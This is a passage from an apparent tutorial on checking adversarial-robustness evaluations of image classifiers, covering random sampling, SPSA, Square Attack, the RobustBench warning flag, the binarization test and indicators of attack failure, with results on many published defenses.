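If random sampling finds an adversarial example for an input that PGD failed to break, the result gives a rough idea of how much PGD missed. If fewer than one in 10 million allowed perturbations were adversarial, 100,000 random draws would have had at most a 1% chance of finding one. PGD therefore probably missed a region large enough to find by random sampling.

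Finding no adversarial example by random sampling tells us much less than finding one. If none of 100,000 random samples is adversarial, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 of the allowed perturbations are. A CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could still have up to about 3 × 10^3775 adversarial examples.

Random noise usually fails even on fragile models. Suppose a linear model's output depends equally on all 3,072 color values, and the model errs once the output changes by half the maximum the budget allows. A gradient attack succeeds easily by moving every value in the right direction. Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε gets about half the directions wrong, so the changes mostly cancel. A standard bound on sums of random signs puts its chance of success below $e^{-384}$, which is less than 10^−166.

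*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* suggests 100,000 or more random draws. Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand on each of about a hundred inputs. They start far from the original image, where errors are easier to find, and after each misclassification they try only smaller perturbations. At 300,000 draws per input, a hundred inputs take 30 million model evaluations. That is a lot of computation for a check that often finds nothing even when a defense is weak, so it makes sense to run it on a small sample.

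### SPSA and the 2018 results

Gradient-free attacks use the model's answers to guide the search, which makes them far more effective than blind sampling. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues adapted such methods to test defenses for masking. Their main attack was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimization method from 1992. Each step works like this:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1.
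2. Evaluate the loss at $x + \delta v$ and $x - \delta v$, where $\delta$ is a small distance.
3. Estimate the gradient as $\hat g = \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$.
4. Average the estimates over many random vectors, take a step that raises the loss, and project back into the budget.

A large enough distance $\delta$ averages out small ripples in the loss. Take the jagged loss from earlier, $L(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$, whose true slope varies between −4 and 6. Measured over a distance of $\delta = 0.1$ on each side, the slope is always between 0.73 and 1.27, so the attack climbs steadily. With $\delta = 0.001$, the estimate is almost the same as the true slope, and the attack does no better than PGD. Masking can therefore make a gradient-free attack fail too if its settings are wrong.

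Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 random vectors per step for up to 100 steps, which comes to at most about 1.6 million model evaluations per image. The table gives accuracy under their reproduction of the original type of attack and under their own attack.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Original type of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | Transfer: 15% | SPSA: 0% |
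| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transfer: 75% | SPSA: about 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Transfer from 21 fixed versions: 36% | PGD on the average loss: 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | Transfer: 75% | PGD on the whole defense: 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD: 47% | SPSA: 51% |

Only the first two defenses needed a gradient-free attack. The PixelDefend figure comes from 100 images, because purifying an image for every query takes a lot of computation. The next two defenses had usable gradients, but their designers had relied on attacks generated on other models to test them. The denoiser had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks, whose designers didn't know which defense they would face, and then failed completely against ordinary PGD.

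On the adversarially trained network, PGD did better than SPSA, as it should. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found PGD more effective against its strongest model, which had 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. It also compared the final losses image by image and found that SPSA did better on few images.

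The agreement between SPSA and PGD didn't make the PGD figure accurate. On a model from the same paper, Croce and Hein measured 60.17% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 56.27% when the attack targeted each wrong class in turn. The original paper had reported 56.30% for that model, so it hadn't relied on plain PGD. SPSA and PGD can agree because they share a weakness, such as an untargeted loss.

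### Square Attack

SPSA has many settings and needs a huge number of queries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proposed a simpler black-box attack that doesn't estimate gradients at all. It uses random search, which differs from random sampling because every attempt builds on the best image found so far. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each color value in a stripe by ε at random.
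2. Pick a square at a random position. For each color channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it shrinks the lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong class, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model errs or the queries run out.

With the ImageNet settings and 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from 50 pixels across to 3 on an image 224 pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. On an undefended ImageNet network, changing squares took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels took 339.

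Square Attack compares points that are far apart, so flat or jagged stretches between them don't affect it. In the one-dimensional examples from the start, it would try only −1 and 1, and 1 is adversarial in both. But because it always moves pixels by the full budget, it can miss errors that occur only at smaller changes. With a budget of 8, for example, it never finds an error that occurs only when a pixel rises by between 2.5 and 3.5.

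A single run of the attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced accuracy to 6.1% on clean logit pairing and 2.6% on logit squeezing, two logit-pairing defenses for MNIST. PGD had done about equally well, but had required 10,000 restarts.

Other black-box attacks can be much weaker. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, a setting in which the network's gradients are masked, and allowed each black-box attack 10,000 queries.

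| Attack | Type | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | White-box | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | White-box | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | Black-box | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Black-box | 75.8% |
| Bandits | Black-box | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Black-box | 2.4% |

PGD outperformed SignHunter and SimBA, as expected, even with a single start, so comparing it with either attack would have shown no sign of gradient masking. SignHunter did badly because it considers only a small set of points within the ℓ2 budget.

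All these black-box attacks need the model's scores. A defense that rounds its scores or returns only a label can stop them without becoming more robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend an attack that uses only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary toward the original image. It often finds perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks but needs many more queries.

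### The RobustBench flag

The RobustBench leaderboard automates the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks. AutoAttack runs its three gradient attacks first, then runs Square Attack on the images that survive. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a warning that appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which means at least 21 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or two images in a sample of 500.

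The k-winners-take-all defense triggered the warning because Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points, to 18.50%, after the gradient attacks had finished. In response, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 7.40%. When they published the benchmark in 2021, this was the only flagged entry among more than 120 evaluations, partly because the leaderboard's rules exclude randomized models, models with zero gradients and models that run an optimization loop.

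A flag from these comparisons doesn't necessarily mean that the defense is broken. In Croce and Hein's tests on nine MNIST models, the black-box Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack. One of those models was proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88% and Square Attack reduced it to 93.97%, so the gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples even though the defense was robust.

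*Indicators of Attack Failure* argues that the flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. It proposes inspecting the gradient attack's own optimization instead. Croce and Hein's results support the objection. Their main comparison includes 11 deterministic models whose published accuracy was more than 10 points too high. Square Attack alone brought accuracy below the published figure for only six of them, and for one of those by just 0.13 points. For one of the other five, the published accuracy was 58.6%, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 64.22% and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 29.35%. That model's designers could have reported that their own attack beat Square Attack, even though their published accuracy was at least 29 points too high. Comparing the attacks input by input might have caught more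 of these cases.

A favorable comparison is even less informative when the model is randomized. On one randomized CIFAR-10 defense with 82.39% clean accuracy, Square Attack reduced accuracy only to 78.61%, although Croce and Hein had adapted it to average over 20 runs of the model per query. Auto-PGD with averaged gradients reduced accuracy to 48.81%.

An evaluator can guard against a weak black-box attack by trying it on the undefended model first. If that model stays accurate under the attack, high accuracy on a defended model is little evidence that the defense works. Uesato and colleagues ran this check on an ordinary ImageNet network with 75% clean accuracy, using a perturbation budget of 2/255. With 256 random vectors per step, accuracy fell to 29% under SPSA and 72% under ZOO, another black-box attack. With 8,192 vectors, it fell to 0% under SPSA and 10% under ZOO.

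## Planting a known adversarial example to test the attack

Comparing attacks reveals a weak one only if another attack does better. If they all fail, the evaluator still doesn't know whether an adversarial example exists. The evaluator can instead change the model so that one certainly exists within the perturbation budget, then check whether the attack finds it.

The simplest version is the control described earlier, which attacks the model with its defense removed. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a framework for testing privacy defenses in language-model systems, requires this kind of control. A defense can pass only if its results are linked to a qualifying run on an undefended reference. But removing the defense removes the component most likely to interfere with the attack, so an attack can succeed on the undefended model and still be useless against the defense.

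*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes the binarization test, which replaces only the last layer of the defended model. The paper compares a robustness claim to a theorem and the evaluation to its proof. A reviewer can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a failed binarization test discredits an evaluation even if no one has broken the defense.

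### How the binarization test works

Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor $f^*$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a linear readout, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of those features. For each test image $x_c$, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw $N_i$ random images around $x_c$ that stay a little inside the perturbation budget. Together with $x_c$ itself, these are the inner points.
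2. Draw $N_b$ random images at a distance of exactly ε from $x_c$. These boundary points are the planted adversarial examples.
3. Run all the images through the unchanged feature extractor and record their features.
4. Train a new linear readout $g$ with two classes, 0 for the inner points and 1 for the boundary points. It has to separate them perfectly. If it can't, skip this image.
5. Combine the two parts into a new classifier, $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$.
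6. Attack $h$ with the original attack, starting from $x_c$ and using the original budget. The attack succeeds if it finds any allowed image that $h$ puts in class 1, whether or not it is a planted one.
7. Attack $h$ again by drawing random perturbations, about as many as the number of queries the original attack made.

The new classifier puts $x_c$ in class 0 and every boundary point in class 1. Since the boundary points lie within the budget, an adversarial example exists for every image that the evaluator didn't skip. The test score is the share of images on which the original attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The random attack's success rate shows how hard the test was.

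If the feature extractor has shattered, vanishing or random gradients, the new classifier has them too. The researchers also rescale the new readout so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, because extreme logits can make an attack fail on their own, as they did on the ballot networks. The evaluator may have to change the loss, since the DLR loss doesn't work with two classes.

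The test needs only the attack's final output, so it works for black-box and transfer attacks as well as gradient attacks. Indicators computed from a gradient attack's run are less general.

### Why a working attack should pass

In a simplified version of the attack's task, the feature extractor returns the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image unchanged, and the planted example raises or lowers each value by ε in a random pattern. The new readout measures how closely a perturbation matches this pattern, on a scale where the clean image scores 0 and the planted example scores 1.

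A random perturbation that changes every value by ε moves about half of them in the right direction, so its score is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.018. The inner points have smaller changes, and the highest score among 999 of them is typically about 0.03. The readout can therefore separate the two classes perfectly with a decision boundary anywhere between about 0.03 and 1.

With the boundary at 0.5, random sampling has practically no chance of crossing it, as in the earlier linear example. PGD crosses it easily because the signs of the gradient match the planted pattern exactly. An attack whose gradient is pure noise does no better than random sampling, so it fails too.

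The difficulty of the test depends on the position of the boundary. At 0.035, about 2.6% of random full-size perturbations cross it, so 200 draws succeed more than 99% of the time and passing the test doesn't show that an attack is any good. At 0.999, the attack has to use almost the whole budget on almost every color value. With a budget of 8/255, ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 are too small and reach a score of only 0.625, so this attack would pass with the boundary at 0.5 but fail at 0.999.

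In a real network, the features don't change in proportion to the pixels, so the attack has to follow a gradient that changes as the input changes. A defense that masks this gradient can stop the attack.

### Setting the difficulty

The evaluator can adjust the test's difficulty in three ways. Adding inner points makes the test harder, because the readout learns to keep more of the surrounding region in class 0. Adding boundary points makes it easier, because the attack has more planted examples to find. Moving the decision boundary toward the planted example makes the test harder, because it shrinks the region that counts as adversarial.

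Zimmermann and colleagues showed how the boundary's position affects the test, using a defense by Mustafa and colleagues that restricts the features in a network's hidden layers. Robust accuracy on the defense itself was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the boundary moved toward the planted example, random sampling, PGD and Auto-PGD all succeeded less often, while FAB succeeded every time. A hard enough test therefore identified the strongest of the three attacks against the real defense.

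A test can also be too hard. Finding the planted example may then be more difficult than finding the adversarial examples of the original model, and a good attack would fail. The researchers recommend this procedure:

1. Start with the hardest configuration.
2. Make the test easier until the attack has a nearly perfect success rate. If no configuration achieves this, the attack has failed.
3. Compare the attack's success rate with that of random sampling in the same configuration. The attack passes only if it does much better.

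This procedure adjusts the test in favor of the attack, so the score means little without random sampling's success rate. A score of 0.98 is good evidence if random sampling succeeds on 3% of images, but almost no evidence if it succeeds on 90%.

In the experiments, Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images, so an attack could miss at most 25 of them and still pass. For most defenses they drew 999 inner points and planted one example per image, which changed every color value by exactly ε. They left a gap of 5% of ε between the inner points and the planted example, and put the decision boundary 99.9% of the way from the closest inner point to the planted example, as measured in the features. (One sentence in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite position, but only this reading fits its explanation of how the setting affects difficulty.)

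The random attack made 400 draws per image, half from inside the budget and half with every color value changed by the full ε. Including the full-size changes raised its success rate significantly, so an evaluator who samples only from the inside may overestimate the test's difficulty. The experiments on all the defenses took about 2,500 GPU hours in total.

### Testing attacks on detectors

For defenses with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the binarization test comes in two versions, and the attack has to pass both.

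In the regular version, the evaluator redraws each boundary point until the detector accepts it, which guarantees that an adversarial example exists that the detector doesn't reject. Some attacks also need a reference image from another class to imitate. For these attacks, the evaluator draws accepted images from outside the budget, at 1.75ε in the experiments, and trains the readout to put them in class 1 too.

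The regular version alone may be too easy to pass. The detector was built for ordinary adversarial examples and may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack could pass while ignoring the detector. The inverted version reverses the detector's decision, so the planted example is one that the detector flags, and the attack has to find a misclassified image that the detector also flags.

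An attack that ignores the detector can't score well on both the regular and inverted versions. Suppose the attack always fools the classifier, and the detector flags the same share $q$ of its images in each version. The attack scores $1-q$ on the regular version and $q$ on the inverted one, so the lower score is at most 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore report the lower score for each detector.

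### Results on thirteen defenses

For each of thirteen published defenses, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attack and a stronger attack that had broken the defense. The table lists the results, which are easiest to read in the workshop version of the paper.

| Defense | How it works | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest activations | Fail | Pass |
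| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into strings of bits | Fail | Pass |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Trains the network to rely on the pixels of the object | Fail | Pass |
| Verma and Swami | Combines an ensemble of readouts | Fail | Pass |
| Pang and colleagues, prototypes | Picks the nearest of several fixed class vectors | Fail | Pass |
| Roth and colleagues | Detector that tests the classifier's confidence | Fail | Pass |
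| ML-LOO | Detector that measures how much each pixel matters | Fail | Pass |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Restricts the features in hidden layers | Fail | Fail |
| Mixup Inference | Mixes the input with other images | Fail | Fail |
| Adversarial Interpolation | Variant of adversarial training | Fail | Fail |
| Shan and colleagues | Detector that plants weaknesses to trap attacks | Fail | Fail |
| Feature Scatter | Variant of adversarial training | Pass | Pass |
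| EMPIR | Ensemble of networks with different numerical precision | Pass | Pass |

The stronger attacks lowered robust accuracy by at least 12% on every defense, so all thirteen original evaluations were too optimistic. The test flagged eleven of them, which is a good detection rate. But because the sample included no sound evaluations of robust models, the experiment doesn't measure how often the test would flag one. Nine of the stronger attacks passed the test, which suggests that a good attack usually can.

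### Two defenses that had not yet been broken

Two of the thirteen defenses had no published break when Zimmermann and colleagues tested them, so the researchers could check whether a low score predicted a break.

In *Adversarial Robustness without Adversarial Training*, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) trained a network so that the pixels it relies on match the object in the image, without using an iterative attack during training. They reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%. On the binarization test, the original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example on about 490 of the 512 images.

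The cause was a bug in how the evaluation code handled batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images, but at test time they should stay fixed. The evaluation code hadn't frozen them, so the model's behavior changed while the attack was running. Counting zero gradients wouldn't reveal this bug, because a gradient can be finite and nonzero but belong to a different function from the one the evaluator wants to attack.

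Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy on the real defense fell to at most 1%. They made both changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

ML-LOO, the other unbroken defense, is a detector. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, erase one pixel at a time and record how much the predicted class's probability falls. If $x_{(i)}$ is the image with pixel $i$ erased and $c$ is the predicted class, the importance of that pixel is

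$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

These values are usually more spread out for adversarial images than for natural ones. The detector measures the spread at the output and at individual hidden units, then combines the measurements to decide whether to reject the image.

The original attack targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. It scored 0.26 on the regular version of the test and 0.63 on the inverted version. The two scores add up to 0.89, roughly what we'd expect from an attack that usually fools the classifier but doesn't control whether the detector flags the result.

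Zimmermann and colleagues built a new PGD attack to make the classifier err and to match the image's features as closely as possible to those of an ordinary image. Matching the features helps the attack avoid rejection by the detector. The attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images.

The test didn't identify the problem in either case. The researchers found the batch normalization bug by inspecting the code, and they had to design the attack on ML-LOO themselves. A low score is a reason to look for a fault, and repeating the test after each repair shows whether the repair helped.

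### Weak evaluations that passed

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, for different reasons.

EMPIR's evaluation used a sound attack but moved each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class. If the model misclassifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog, this attack pushes the image away from "dog" and may turn the prediction into "cat". The evaluator then counts the image as robust. Robust accuracy fell drastically once the attack used the correct labels.

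The binarization test can't catch this bug because the new classifier always classifies the clean image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to an integration bug in software, where a function works when tested alone but another part of the program calls it with the wrong arguments. A simple way to catch it is to look for images that the model gets wrong without an attack and right after one. A deterministic model can't be robust on an image that it already misclassifies, so any such image counted as robust is an error in the evaluation.

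Feature Scatter's evaluation passed because the test was too easy. Random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of images, even after the researchers increased the inner points from 999 to 9,999. They suspect that far more points would make the test hard enough. Under their own tuning procedure, the result is better read as inconclusive than as a pass, because the original attack could not beat random sampling by much.

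According to *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Feature Scatter may mask its gradients even though it generally passes the 2018 tests for gradient masking. It also passes the unbounded check, as described earlier.

### Successful attacks that failed

Four of the stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken their defenses. This suggests that the defenses' measured accuracy under these attacks may still be too high, though it doesn't cast doubt on the breaks.

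Some evidence supports that interpretation. The researchers who broke Mixup Inference said that their attack could be improved. The attacks on Adversarial Interpolation and on Mustafa and colleagues' defense came from the AutoAttack collection, and nobody had adapted them to those defenses. The latter defense's accuracy under FAB was less than a tenth of its accuracy under Auto-PGD, so even a good attack can miss many adversarial examples. For Shan and colleagues' detector, Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack exists but didn't produce one. In that case the test may have been harder than the real task.

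### Readouts that are not linear

If the original model doesn't use a linear readout, the evaluator has to build a two-class version of the readout it does use. Verma and Swami's defense combines an ensemble of readouts, so Zimmermann and colleagues trained an ensemble of two-class readouts. Pang and colleagues' defense maps each image to a vector and chooses the class with the closest prototype. To test it, Zimmermann and colleagues assigned one prototype to the inner points and another to the boundary points, then retrained the linear layer that maps features to prototypes.

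The evaluator should also be able to adapt a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which classifies an image by a vote among the $k$ closest stored examples, by replacing the stored examples with the inner and boundary points. With $k=5$, a single planted example would always be outvoted, so the evaluator would have to store at least three copies of it. Zimmermann and colleagues expect the test to be harder to adapt to classifiers that compare how likely an image is under a generative model of each class. These have no separate final layer to retrain, and the test may be impossible for some of them.

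A test that replaces the readout also can't detect a fault that exists only in the original one. If a defense's last layer masks gradients and the evaluator substitutes an ordinary linear layer, the attack may pass the test and fail on the real model. The project's web page, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), advises a defense's designers to develop their own tests to suit their claims. Such a test should keep every component that could plausibly interfere with the attack.

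### Later use

The binarization test doesn't seem to have been widely adopted. The official code from Zimmermann and colleagues had 18 stars and three forks on GitHub in April 2025, though these are poor measures of how many people have used the idea.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later used the binarization test in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them using several of the network's layers, and combines the predictions with an operation called CrossMax. Its designers had evaluated it with AutoAttack. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that evaluation, the defense kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the binarization test, the original evaluation code found the planted example only 60% of the time.

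That score correctly indicated that the defense was weaker than it seemed. CrossMax was masking the gradients, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple average while searching for adversarial examples, then tested them on the real defense. This change, together with EoT, more iterations and a different loss, reduced accuracy to 11.3% on a sample of 100 images. They don't report a binarization score for the stronger attack, which would have shown whether the test distinguishes it from the original attack.

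The score doesn't show how much an evaluation overstates accuracy. This evaluation scored 0.60 and overstated accuracy by about 50 points, while Sarkar and colleagues' scored 0.04 and overstated it by about 59. A planted example tests how well the attack searches the modified model, not how many adversarial examples the original model has.

The result also shows why an attack that works well on most models may need testing again on a new defense. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks under standardized conditions. The ranking helps an evaluator choose a well-written attack to start with, but it can't show that the attack works on a defense outside the benchmark, which is the problem the binarization test addresses.

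An attack can also be wrong because its perturbations are too large. The attack in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report had this bug. It ran in several stages and measured the budget at each stage from the previous stage's output, so after $k$ stages a pixel could have moved by as much as $k \cdot 8/255$. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the mistake. An attack with this bug would find planted examples easily, so the binarization test has to measure the distance from the clean image independently of the attack code. Zhang and colleagues now save the final adversarial images to disk and check them with a separate script that uses the original defense and data.

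## Software that computes indicators of attack failure

A low score on the binarization test shows that an attack is too weak but doesn't identify the fault. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Maura Pintor and colleagues, presents software that helps find it. The software records the gradients, losses and images from the attack's run and computes six indicators from them. Each indicator responds to one known fault and comes with a suggested repair. Three other tools automate part of this work. AutoAttack prints warnings during an evaluation, AttackBench ranks attack implementations, and Auto-ART screens models before the attack starts.

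### Six faults and six indicators

For each input, an indicator is 1 if it detects its fault and 0 if it doesn't.

| Fault | Indicator | It is 1 if | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 nearby points | EoT |
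| Implementation error | Silent success | The attack's last image is not adversarial but an earlier one was | Return the best image |
| Attack has not converged | Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps made at least 1% of the total progress | More or larger steps |
| Attack is not adaptive | Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | A loss that covers the whole defense |
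| Misclassification is out of reach | Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

The first two faults come from the model and the loss, so the evaluator can look for them before running the attack. The other four show up only in the attack's results.

Pintor and colleagues say they were the first to identify the implementation error and the unreachable misclassification. The second claim is slightly overstated, because the 2018 list of symptoms already included unbounded attacks that fall short of 100% success. Pintor and colleagues added the explanation that the attack gets stuck in a flat region or another bad local optimum.

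The transfer failure indicator lets evaluators measure whether an attack is adaptive, which they otherwise have to judge for themselves. An attack that ignores a defense's detector is effectively an attack on a substitute model without the detector. If its images fool the substitute but not the full defense, the attack should have taken the detector into account. But the indicator is also 0 when the attack fails on the substitute, so it can miss a non-adaptive attack that is weak.

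### Unstable predictions

Let $L_0$ be the loss at the input and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ the losses at $s$ random points close to it. The indicator uses the average relative difference, capped at 1:

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Pintor and colleagues draw 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the input and set the indicator to 1 if $V$ is at least 10%. If the loss is 2.0 at the input and differs by an average of 0.8 at the sampled points, $V$ is 0.8/2.0, or 40%, and the indicator is 1.

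They chose the threshold after measuring $V$ on nine models, with ten images each. $V$ averaged 41% for k-winners-take-all, 100% for a defense that transforms its inputs at random, and at most about 3% for the other seven models. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have given the same verdicts. However, they then tested the indicator on the same nine models, so the results don't show how well the threshold works on new ones.

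A distance of 0.001 is also much shorter than a PGD step that changes every color value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.003, which has an ℓ2 length of about 0.17. The indicator can therefore miss ripples that are large enough to send PGD in the wrong direction. For example, on the jagged loss from earlier, $L(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$, $V$ is at most about 0.6% near $x = 0.5$.

The paper's formula for the indicator uses an ℓ2 ball, but its pseudocode draws each value from an interval of width 0.001, so anyone who reimplements the indicator has to choose between them. On a CIFAR-10 image, the pseudocode gives perturbations about 16 times as long. Dividing by $L_0$ can also cause false alarms on very confident models, because a tiny change in the loss is large relative to an $L_0$ close to zero.

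### Incomplete optimization

The convergence indicator measures how much of the attack's progress came at the end. Let $M_t$ be the highest loss that the attack has reached by step $t$, in a run of $n$ steps. The share of progress made in the last $k$ steps is

$$D = \frac{M_n - M_{n-k}}{M_n - M_0}$$

Pintor and colleagues use $k = 10$ and set the indicator to 1 if $D$ is at least 1%. (They write attacks as lowering a loss instead of raising it, so their version tracks the lowest loss.)

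Suppose an attack of 15 steps produces these losses, starting with the clean image: 0.20, 0.60, 1.00, 1.30, 1.60, 1.80, 1.70, 1.90, 1.85, 2.00, 1.95, 2.05, 2.00, 2.10, 2.05, 2.20.

1. The highest loss rises from 0.20 to 2.20, so the total progress is 2.00.
2. Ten steps before the end is step 5, when the highest loss was 1.80.
3. The last ten steps therefore raised it by 0.40, and $D$ = 0.40 / 2.00 = 20%.

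The attack needs more steps. If the evaluator extends it to 50 steps, and the highest loss so far is 2.398 at step 40 and 2.400 at step 50, $D$ falls to about 0.09% and the indicator is 0. The small drops in the sequence don't affect $D$, because it is computed only from the highest loss so far.

The indicator can also be 0 when the attack is faulty. An attack that keeps jumping back and forth over an adversarial example stops improving its highest loss, so $D$ falls to zero even though smaller steps would succeed. If the gradient is exactly zero, the attack makes no progress and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The published value for this case is 0, so an attack that never moved counts as converged.

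The indicator has the opposite problem with very short runs. If an attack has only ten steps, the last ten steps are the whole run, so $D$ is 100% whenever the attack makes any progress. Ten steps are often too few, but $D$ would be 100% even if the attack had converged within them.

### The order of the checks

Pintor and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Choose an attack, its settings and the inputs.
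2. Check ten random inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions. If either indicator is 1 for even one input, repair the fault first.
3. Run the attack on all the inputs.
4. Check for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. Make the matching repairs and rerun the attack on the affected inputs.
5. If these indicators are all 0 but the attack still fails, run it without a limit on ten inputs. If it fails on any of them, change the loss.

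This order avoids wasting compute on a full attack with useless gradients. Software can make some of the repairs automatically, such as adding a wrapper around the attack that keeps the best image, but designing a new loss still takes a person who understands the defense.

Ten inputs are enough to detect a fault that affects most of the data, but not a rare one. A fault that affects 26% of inputs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among ten, while one that affects 5% has only a 40% chance. Likewise, an indicator that is wrongly 1 for 5% of inputs will raise a false alarm on 40% of sound evaluations of ten inputs.

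### Seven defenses before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defenses, using 100 test images for each. Earlier work had shown that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so the experiment tests whether the indicators would have caught known mistakes. They also ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, the better of the two Auto-PGD runs, and the repaired attack.

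| Defense | Indicators for the original attack | Original | Auto-PGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients; unconstrained failure (10 of 10) | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions (10 of 10); silent success (23%); incomplete optimization (11%); unconstrained failure (4 of 10) | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions (10 of 10); silent success (33%); incomplete optimization (90%) | 32% | 12% | 0% |
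| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained failure (3 of 10) | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Incomplete optimization (74%); transfer failure (6%); unconstrained failure (8 of 10) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, transfer attack | Transfer failure (78%) | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained failure (10 of 10) | 75% | 2% | 3% |

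At least one indicator detected a fault in every original attack, and the repairs reduced accuracy to below 10% each time. Without any diagnosis, Auto-PGD did about as well as the repaired attacks on four of the defenses. It was much weaker on k-winners-take-all, input transformations and JPEG compression, where the attack needed EoT or BPDA, and the indicators also detected faults in those runs.

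An evaluator who ran Auto-PGD with only one loss could have badly overestimated the robustness of other defenses too. With cross-entropy, the distilled network kept 99% accuracy, more than under the original attack. With DLR, Deep Neural Rejection kept 20%. Its scores all become nearly equal on unfamiliar images, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small and causes the loss to saturate.

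The repairs varied a lot in how much work they took:

- For the distilled network, it was enough to attack the logits instead of the softmax output.
- For ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to disagree with one another, the researchers raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100.
- For k-winners-take-all, they averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, kept the best image from each run and added more steps.

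The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still showed incomplete optimization on 6% of images, and it failed on two out of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation size. Pintor and colleagues took this to mean that a better attack could lower the remaining 9% robust accuracy.

Two of the warnings on ensemble diversity follow from the number and size of the original attack's steps. The attack took ten steps of 0.003, so its incomplete-optimization indicator had to be 1 wherever the attack made progress. The steps add up to 0.030, slightly less than the budget of 0.031, so the attack couldn't reach the budget and removing it couldn't help.

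The paper gives the perturbation budget for the distillation result as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. At 0.5, the gray-picture bound limits robust accuracy to about 10%. If that was the budget, the original figure of 95% was impossible and could have been rejected without an indicator.

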